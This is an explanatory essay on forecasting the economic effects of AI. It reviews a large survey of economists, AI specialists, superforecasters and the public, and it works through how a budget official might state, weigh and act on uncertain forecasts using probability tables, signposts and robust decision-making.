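Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, from the Chicago Fed, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, ran the most detailed survey of economic forecasts about AI. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours, which probably kept out careless answers but also put off most of the people invited. Only 147 of 4,866 experts, about 3 per cent, finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title as the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the economists "leading", though only two came from the group the researchers had selected as well known. The participating economists were also younger and more often European than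 those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if the system was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe capability, and respondents had to judge adoption for themselves.

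| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39 per cent | 47 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 45 per cent | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Public | 41 per cent | 41 per cent | 18 per cent |

The AI specialists put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 62 per cent, almost the same as the economists' 61. Each group then made an overall forecast for the economy, taking everything into account, and a separate forecast for each of the three scenarios, assuming it came true. The next table gives the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. The growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before each date. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62 per cent.

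| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2030, if rapid | Growth, 2050 | Growth, 2050, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation, 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 60.0 | 57.7 |

Accounts of the survey give different forecasts for economic growth under rapid AI progress. The abstract gives "around 4%" for experts in general, while the institute's summary gives 3.5 per cent, which is the economists' median for 2050. Economists were very unsure of that number, and their typical 80 per cent range ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

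Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compared the economists' forecasts of labour force participation in the rapid and slow scenarios, 55.0 and 59.2 per cent, and applied the difference to about 270 million adults. Strictly, this counts people who leave the labour force, some of whom might retire early on their investments. The economists expected 6 per cent unemployment in the rapid scenario, and the AI specialists expected 8 per cent. Both forecasts are well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Dario Amodei has said is possible within five years.

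The economists' most surprising answers were about distribution. Their forecasts imply that the economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in their ordinary forecast, but they put median household income only 7 per cent higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. They also expected labour's share of income to be 45 per cent instead of 50, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of wealth, compared with 71 per cent in 2023. Most of the extra output would go to people who already own a lot. These are median answers to separate questions, so perhaps no single economist holds this combination of views.

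People who expect such capable machines still forecast little growth. In their written reasons, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity and personal computers as examples. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. The survey screen prominently displayed historical data, which may have moved their forecasts closer to past values.

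### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

After comparing published forecasts, the economist Tom Cunningham wrote in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work. Karger and colleagues tested this claim on their own respondents and reached the opposite conclusion.

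The variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 has four parts. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 78.7 per cent, and their uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for another 4.9 per cent. Disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario is likely accounts for 0.3 per cent. The typical disagreement about the economy is about 0.6 percentage points of growth, and the typical disagreement about AI is under 0.1.

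The economists' median forecasts explain this result. They expected growth of 2.0 per cent in the slow scenario, 2.6 per cent in the moderate and 3.3 per cent in the rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 per cent. If someone raises the chance of the rapid scenario from 14 to 50 per cent and shrinks the other two in proportion, her forecast rises only to 2.8 per cent. People who think rapid AI would add about a percentage point to growth can therefore disagree widely about how likely it is and still make similar growth forecasts.

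If everyone believed the rapid scenario would bring 20 per cent growth, the same change in odds would raise the forecast from 4.8 to 11.2 per cent, and nearly all the disagreement would be about AI. Cunningham's comparison included people who believe something like this, but few such people took part in the survey. Both findings can therefore be right about the people they cover.

The survey's categories may also have hidden some disagreement about AI. Two economists could accept the rapid scenario while one pictures systems barely above its threshold and the other pictures systems far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count this as disagreement about economics, but they think it rarely happened, because respondents' written reasons described similar systems. The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and any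 disagreement about how AI will develop over the following twenty years also counts as economic. The researchers also capped extreme growth forecasts at 10 per cent when pooling the answers, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

One piece of evidence favours Karger and colleagues. When the institute put similar questions to its standing panel in February 2026, respondents gave the rapid scenario higher odds, but their economic forecasts hardly differed. Some disagreements between the camps, however, are evidently about both AI and the economy. Bayesian Investor, for example, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and weak links to matter less.

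Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) instead attributes the disagreement to different starting beliefs, which no evidence has yet been strong enough to change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 per cent. The organisers had the two groups exchange arguments and paid them for predicting each other's answers. Afterwards the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent, while the AI experts' was still 25. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

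The essay's author, a sceptic who had argued the same points three years earlier in Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, concludes that both sides' arguments are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive or ordinary growth depending on its inputs. If a new argument is twice as likely to look convincing when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't, it should raise the superforecaster's probability of explosive growth only from 2.5 to about 5 per cent. Raising it to 25 per cent would take evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Another paper won't provide evidence that strong, but a few years of productivity growth above 5 per cent might.

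This seems right about explosive growth by 2100, which nobody can test soon. It fits smaller questions less well, since the Danish data gave economists a reason to change their minds about young workers. People can also accept that an upheaval is possible without forecasting one. ČT24's *Experti vyzývají k opatřením kvůli ekonomickým dopadům AI* reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu, Cunningham and more than 200 others signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent was an estimate of what AI would probably add in ten years, and he can stand by it while worrying about a much larger change. Korinek, who helped to organise the statement, had joined Anthropic's economics team in March.

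### When nobody knows what AI will be for

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that firms will use AI for whatever cuts their costs. Acemoglu himself now asks whose objectives AI systems serve, in a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). What governments and companies want affects the economic forecast at several points, sometimes more than AI's capability does.

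Military spending on AI has little economic effect at its present size. The Pentagon's request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI is about 0.04 per cent of GDP. National accounts count a drone as output when the government buys it, even if it sits in a warehouse and adds nothing to later production. A big military programme could therefore raise measured growth for a few years without making the economy more productive. It would also compete for chips, but if effective computing power grows tenfold a year and the armed forces take a tenth of it, civilian users fall only about 17 days behind where they would otherwise be.

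Civilian users would lose much more if a government or developer kept the best systems from them. If the gain from AI builds up evenly over ten years, ordinary firms lose a tenth of it for each year they can't buy the leading models. Selective access also changes who benefits. Suppose approved companies, which produce a fifth of output, get a model that saves twice as much as the one everyone else can buy. Using Acemoglu's inputs, the national gain rises from 0.66 to about 0.8 per cent, and a third of it goes to those companies.

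Limits on the use of AI matter more as AI becomes more capable. Health care makes up about 18 per cent of American GDP. If regulators kept AI out of it entirely, Acemoglu's estimate would fall only from 0.66 to about 0.54 per cent, assuming health care has its proportional share of the affected tasks. But if machines did everything else for free, the same ban would become the main limit on growth, and output could rise to no more than 5.6 times its old level.

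Karger and colleagues asked economists how six policies would affect the economy by 2030, and the economists expected redistribution to have the clearest effect on jobs. With rapid AI progress, they expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labour force participation by 2 percentage points and a federal job guarantee to raise it by 2. That 4-point gap is larger than the 2.2-point gap they expected between slow and rapid AI progress. They expected retraining for displaced workers to add 1 point, and a federal AI programme costing 0.4 per cent of GDP to add 0.2 to 0.3 points to yearly growth.

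Of the economists, 14 per cent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public. The economists gave less than a 1 per cent chance that either a job guarantee or a basic income would pass by the end of 2026. But voters could choose differently after a few years of visible job losses, so nobody can work out the participation rate for 2035 from a capability forecast alone.

Tax revenue also depends on how income is divided between labour and capital. Suppose the government takes 25 per cent of income from work and 15 per cent of income from capital. If labour's share falls from 55 to 45 per cent, revenue falls from 20.5 to 19.5 per cent of GDP with no change in the law. That is about $310 billion a year in a $31 trillion economy. The economy would have to be about 5 per cent larger to bring in as much revenue as before. That is a bigger gain than most of the modest estimates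 of AI's effect by 2035.

### How official forecasters handle it

In figures that Karger and colleagues cite, CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year from 2025 to 2029, while the surveyed economists expect 1.2 per cent. If that gap lasted ten years, GDP would end up about 4 per cent higher than CBO projects. Not all of the gap comes from AI, but the economists' answers imply that AI will add roughly 0.3 points to productivity growth, about half as much as computers did in the late 1990s and three times the 0.1 points that CBO allows for AI.

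The two forecasts of participation are even further apart. CBO expects about 62 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, close to today's level, and the economists expect 58. That gap is about 10 million people at the present population, though the gap for 2035 is much smaller. On growth, most other official and private forecasters are closer to CBO than to the surveyed economists. Of the nine medium-term forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8, is above the economists' 2.5.

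Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a central estimate that AI might raise the trend growth of GDP per head to 2.1 per cent for ten years. They also published a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity and GDP falls to zero (Thornhill, *Who's right about AI*). A finance ministry can learn little from a chart of the two until someone attaches probabilities to them, and the central estimate differs from ordinary growth by less than the usual error in a ten-year forecast.

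CBO also has to assume that tax and benefit laws will stay broadly as they are, because Congress uses its baseline to measure what new laws would cost. It can't include a job guarantee or a new tax on capital, even if its economists think mass layoffs would make one likely. This hardly matters in a slow scenario, but in a rapid one the baseline would combine very capable machines with a government that does nothing about them, which is perhaps the least likely outcome.

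## Stating the forecast and deciding with it

The budget official has to give Congress a single baseline, so she has to report anything she knows about other outcomes alongside it. She could give a probability for each outcome, forecasts that depend on stated conditions, a few scenarios, or the observations that would make her change her mind. Each can mislead, so she will probably need more than one.

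### A distribution instead of a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, is known for predicting early dates, but his forecast spans decades. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo just said "4 years", almost everyone would take him to mean three to five.

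The forecast is easier to use when divided by American presidential terms. It gives a 28 per cent chance during the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later. A ministry that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

A smooth curve can make forecasters seem to know more than they do. Kokotajlo's figures for the 2050s rest on judgement, and he has no past cases to check them against. A curve also can't make up for a vague definition of the event being forecast. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that both doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Readers objected online that the two could happen years apart, so each would need its own distribution. Ord answered that planners using a more precise milestone, such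 as the automation of remote jobs, would still have to guess how its date relates to the deadline they care about.

Some readers can't work with a curve. The forecaster can give them the years by which she thinks the chance of the event reaches 25, 50 and 75 per cent, or say that she can't rule it out before 2030 and thinks it will probably happen before 2040.

### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

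Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected annual growth in 2050 of 2.0 per cent if AI progress is slow, 2.8 per cent if it is moderate and 3.5 per cent if it is rapid. A legislator who disagrees with the economists about how fast AI will progress can weight these figures by the probability she gives each scenario.

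The three cases are less distinct than their medians make them look. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' range for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5 to 61.0 per cent. The top of that range is above their median for slow progress, which is 59.2 per cent.

Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. Suppose forecasters expect 8 per cent unemployment if Congress passes a large retraining programme and 5 per cent if it doesn't. They may think Congress would pass the programme only in a slump. Karger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking directly how much each policy would change the outcome.

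Scenarios are better for practising decisions than for estimating odds. Girven, of RAND, reports that his team has run 52 two-hour exercises, each based on one of nine crises involving AGI, with policymakers, researchers and company leaders. Participants might learn from such an exercise that two agencies each expect the other to act, which they could not learn from a probability. But the details that make a scenario convincing also make it less likely to come true. If a scenario has six independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 26 per cent. When an office publishes three scenarios, readers also tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.

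### Six outcomes for the budget office

The official can combine these forms in a small table. For AI capability in 2035, she might give a slow path a 40 per cent chance, a moderate path 45 per cent and a rapid path 15 per cent. These odds are close to those economists gave for 2030. She could reasonably raise the odds of the rapid path, since AI will have had five more years to advance.

She also considers whether the government will aim to have firms adopt AI quickly, with no new benefits, or to protect the incomes of people who lose work. She expects protection to become more likely as job losses grow, and gives it a 30 per cent chance on the slow path, 40 per cent on the moderate and 60 per cent on the rapid. The effects in the table are changes in the 2035 budget balance from the baseline, in percentage points of GDP. A plus sign means a smaller deficit.

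| AI capability | Quick adoption: chance | Quick adoption: effect | Protected incomes: chance | Protected incomes: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28 per cent | 0 | 12 per cent | −0.5 |
| Moderate | 27 per cent | +1 | 18 per cent | 0 |
| Rapid | 6 per cent | +2 | 9 per cent | −6 |

These effects are invented, but she can show how she got them. Federal spending is about 23 per cent of GDP. If moderate progress makes the economy 5 per cent larger and Congress doesn't spend the extra revenue, spending falls to about 22 per cent of GDP, a gain of 1 point. If rapid progress makes the economy 15 per cent larger, spending falls by 3 points, but the government loses 1 point of revenue as income moves from wages to capital, so the gain is 2 points. Protecting incomes costs half a point if progress is slow and 1 point if it is moderate. If progress is rapid, she assumes that the government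 pays 270 million adults $1,000 a month without raising taxes. That costs $3.2 trillion a year, about 8 per cent of a $42 trillion economy, and turns the 2-point gain into a 6-point loss.

The probability-weighted mean effect is a deficit 0.2 points larger, but the outcomes span 8 points, and the cell with a 9 per cent chance accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. Anyone who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that AI hardly matters for the budget.

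Whether the mean forecast is for a larger or smaller deficit depends on politics. If the government is 40 per cent likely to protect incomes on the rapid path, instead of 60, the mean becomes a very small reduction in the deficit. The official would help Congress more by describing the one-in-eleven chance of a deficit 6 points larger, and what would cause it, than by adjusting the baseline by 0.2 points.

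### Signs that would change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose observable triggers for reassessing their assumptions. They suggest two: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Both need tighter definitions. The first must specify a success rate and how tidy the tasks may be, and the second must specify how closely people may direct the work. Anthropic's own figures were 26 per cent or over 90 per cent depending on how closely people directed it.

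The official can also decide in advance how much a particular sign would change her forecast. Suppose the sign is independent confirmation, by the end of 2027, that AI completes month-long software projects in ordinary firms. She thinks this has an 80 per cent chance of happening on the rapid path, 40 per cent on the moderate and 10 per cent on the slow. If it happens, her probability for the rapid path rises from 15 to 35 per cent, and the mean extra deficit she expects rises from 0.2 to 0.7 points. If it hasn't happened by then, her probability for the rapid path falls to about 5 per cent, a revision she could not make if she had set no deadline.

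Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single result has changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

This is a good reason to leave the response open, but an open response also lets officials keep reassessing without ever acting. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues for firmer commitments. It contends that companies' safety policies control their own releases well, but that without shared triggers and responses agreed in advance, a crisis could lead to paralysis or improvisation. A reasonable compromise is to fix who must decide and by when, but leave the decision itself open.

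Some signals deserve more trust than others, and Sarma and colleagues rank them.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | It may not bring more ability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
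| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No agreement between disciplines |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. The third rating looks generous, because the dates given by surveys, forecasting sites and models can all move earlier when the people behind them read the same news and one another's work. The official's own subject, the economic effect, is in the lowest group, which is another reason to publish the table of six outcomes.

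### When disagreement matters

Many decisions don't depend on which forecaster is right. If a preparation costs C and would avert a loss of L, it pays on average when the chance of the loss is above C ÷ L. Forecasters who disagree about that chance still support the same decision if their estimates are all above or all below C ÷ L. Road authorities can use the same rule to decide whether to spread salt when there is some chance of ice.

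Suppose a backup system for benefit payments costs a government 1 unit of money and would avert a loss of 20 units if hackers using AI shut down the main system. The threshold for buying it is a 5 per cent chance of such an attack. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10 per cent expects the backup to save 2 units, and one who puts it at 60 per cent expects it to save 12, so both forecasts justify buying it. If the backup costs 6 units, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, and only the second forecast justifies buying it.

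The rule also shows what a better forecast is worth. An official who thinks the two forecasters equally likely to be right puts the chance at 35 per cent. If the backup costs 6, she buys it and gains 1 on average (0.35 × 20 − 6). If she could first find out who was right, she would buy it only if it was the second forecaster, and her average gain would rise to 3. Finding out is therefore worth up to 2 to her. If the backup cost 1, finding out would be worth nothing, because she would buy the backup whichever forecaster was right.

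The size of the loss is often less certain than its probability. If the backup saves only half of the 20, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. If someone claims the loss would be 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that excessive precaution does harm that is hard to measure, such as rules that favour large firms and research that nobody starts. The official should therefore ask for evidence for the size of the loss as well as its probability, and compare the preparation with other uses of the money.

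Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that are useful no matter when AI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate it. They think security policy should respond to a model's capabilities before the model is released, while help for displaced workers can wait until AI's effects are measurable. But they note that the systems for delivering that help take years to build, so governments have to start building them before the spending begins.

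### Ord's case for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among informed people should widen everyone's forecast, because anyone with a narrow range must assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. His own 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Officials also can't wait until the uncertainty is resolved, because the changes will probably have begun by then.

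Ord wants governments to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take years to have an effect. A book takes about five years to do so, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. Plans for later dates also have to suit a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead in AI, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment may have changed which rules voters will accept.

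In the online discussion, one critic accepted the wide range but still thought that most people should concentrate on early dates. The critic gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The critic argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that few people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Work aimed at early dates also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, and the reverse is less true. Another reader replied that belief in early arrival is itself harmful, because AI companies use it to justify pushing ahead.

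How much this dispute matters depends on how much more good the work does if AI comes early. Suppose work aimed at the next five years does three times as much good if AI comes in that period as work aimed at later dates does if AI comes later. With Ord's 20 per cent, early work scores 0.6 (0.2 × 3) and late work 0.8 (0.8 × 1). With the critic's 50 per cent, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Ord should therefore choose late work and the critic early work, but if early work did more than four times as much good, both should choose early work. The comparison is rough because the two define the milestone differently.

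A third commenter thinks that safety researchers don't hedge enough against early arrival, because many study problems they could not solve in a few years and too few try to gain time by slowing AI down. The objection is only to how people now divide their effort, and is compatible with Ord's wide range.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision-making starts from a plan instead of a prediction. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. A computer model then runs each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. The analysts look for the combinations in which a plan fails, and the officials compare ways of repairing it. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a plan.

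A water agency in Southern California used the method on its 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. The plan cost far more than expected in 120 of 200 cases, mostly when rainfall declined, less water seeped into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than planners had assumed, all at the same time. A version that kept the same first steps, but had the agency check supply every five years and act if the gap grew too large, reduced these overruns to about 30 cases. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which had overruns in 25.

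The other example involves the budget official's own office. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The CBO and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without the guarantee Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money over most of the plausible range. The official estimate depended on a guess about what future legislators would want, as do estimates of AI's effect on the budget.

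Both examples come from the organisation that developed the method, and neither shows that the chosen policy turned out well. Failure in 120 of 200 cases also does not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure, because the analysts picked the cases to cover a range of possibilities, not to match their likelihood. Slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) recommend the method where uncertainty is deep, the problem is complex and there are many ways to hedge. AI policy seems to qualify, but the method also needs a model that links assumptions to results. Economists have almost no tested models of how AI spreads, and running a model more times will not reveal a danger it leaves out.

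The idea is still useful without a computer. In the official's table, unchanged tax law fails badly only when rapid progress coincides with large new benefits, so she could look for a fix for that case, such as a tax that starts when the payments do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to foreign policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to strengthen its defences and avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of planning to win the race or slow it down.

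### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms and users depend on it that change is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard it is to foresee the harm, he recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car worried most about dust from untarred roads.

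Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A benefits ministry, for example, could pay an extra $500,000 for a contract that makes it easy to change its AI supplier. If the contract would save $10 million when the ministry has to switch, the extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of having to switch is above 5 per cent. After the Pentagon's months of work to replace Claude, few buyers should put the chance much below that.

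The dilemma is not absolute. Pilot projects can reveal some effects early, and governments eventually banned leaded petrol, though only after decades of harm. Some decisions about AI are also easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before an irreversible step than before a trial they can stop.

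### Scores and excuses

Some critics say that scenario writers can never be wrong, because they claim only that something could happen. This criticism is fair when a scenario has no numbers. Writers can answer it by giving each scenario a probability, naming someone to judge which scenario came closest, and adding dated predictions, as *AI 2027* did. Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the government never pays a basic income, nobody will learn whether the official's figure of −6 was right, although people can still score the odds she gave of the policy being adopted.

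A wide distribution can justify acting now, even though "some time in the next hundred years" gives an official no date to prepare for. Ord's distribution includes about a 10 per cent chance within three years, so anyone who accepts it should already make every preparation with a 5 per cent threshold. But for an expensive measure with a threshold of 30 per cent, an official using the same distribution could wait until it is too late to prepare. She can reduce that risk by spending a little now to shorten the preparation, because a measure that takes one year to put in place can wait longer for evidence than one that takes five.

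### Judging someone else's forecast

An official who receives a forecast from a company, a think tank or another ministry can check it with nine questions:

1. Does it concern capability, deployment or effect, and who will decide whether it came true?
2. What probability does it give for the date by which you would have to act?
3. Does it depend on a condition, and how likely is that condition?
4. Which trend does it extend, and how far does the answer move if the trend starts a year or two later?
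5. What does it assume that governments, armies and companies will want, and does the evidence come from speeches or from spending and use?
6. How accurate were the forecaster's earlier forecasts of the same kind, over a similar length of time?
7. What does the forecaster gain if you believe it?
8. What would change the forecaster's mind, by what date and by how much?
9. Would you decide differently if the probability were half or twice as high? If not, you can act without settling the argument.
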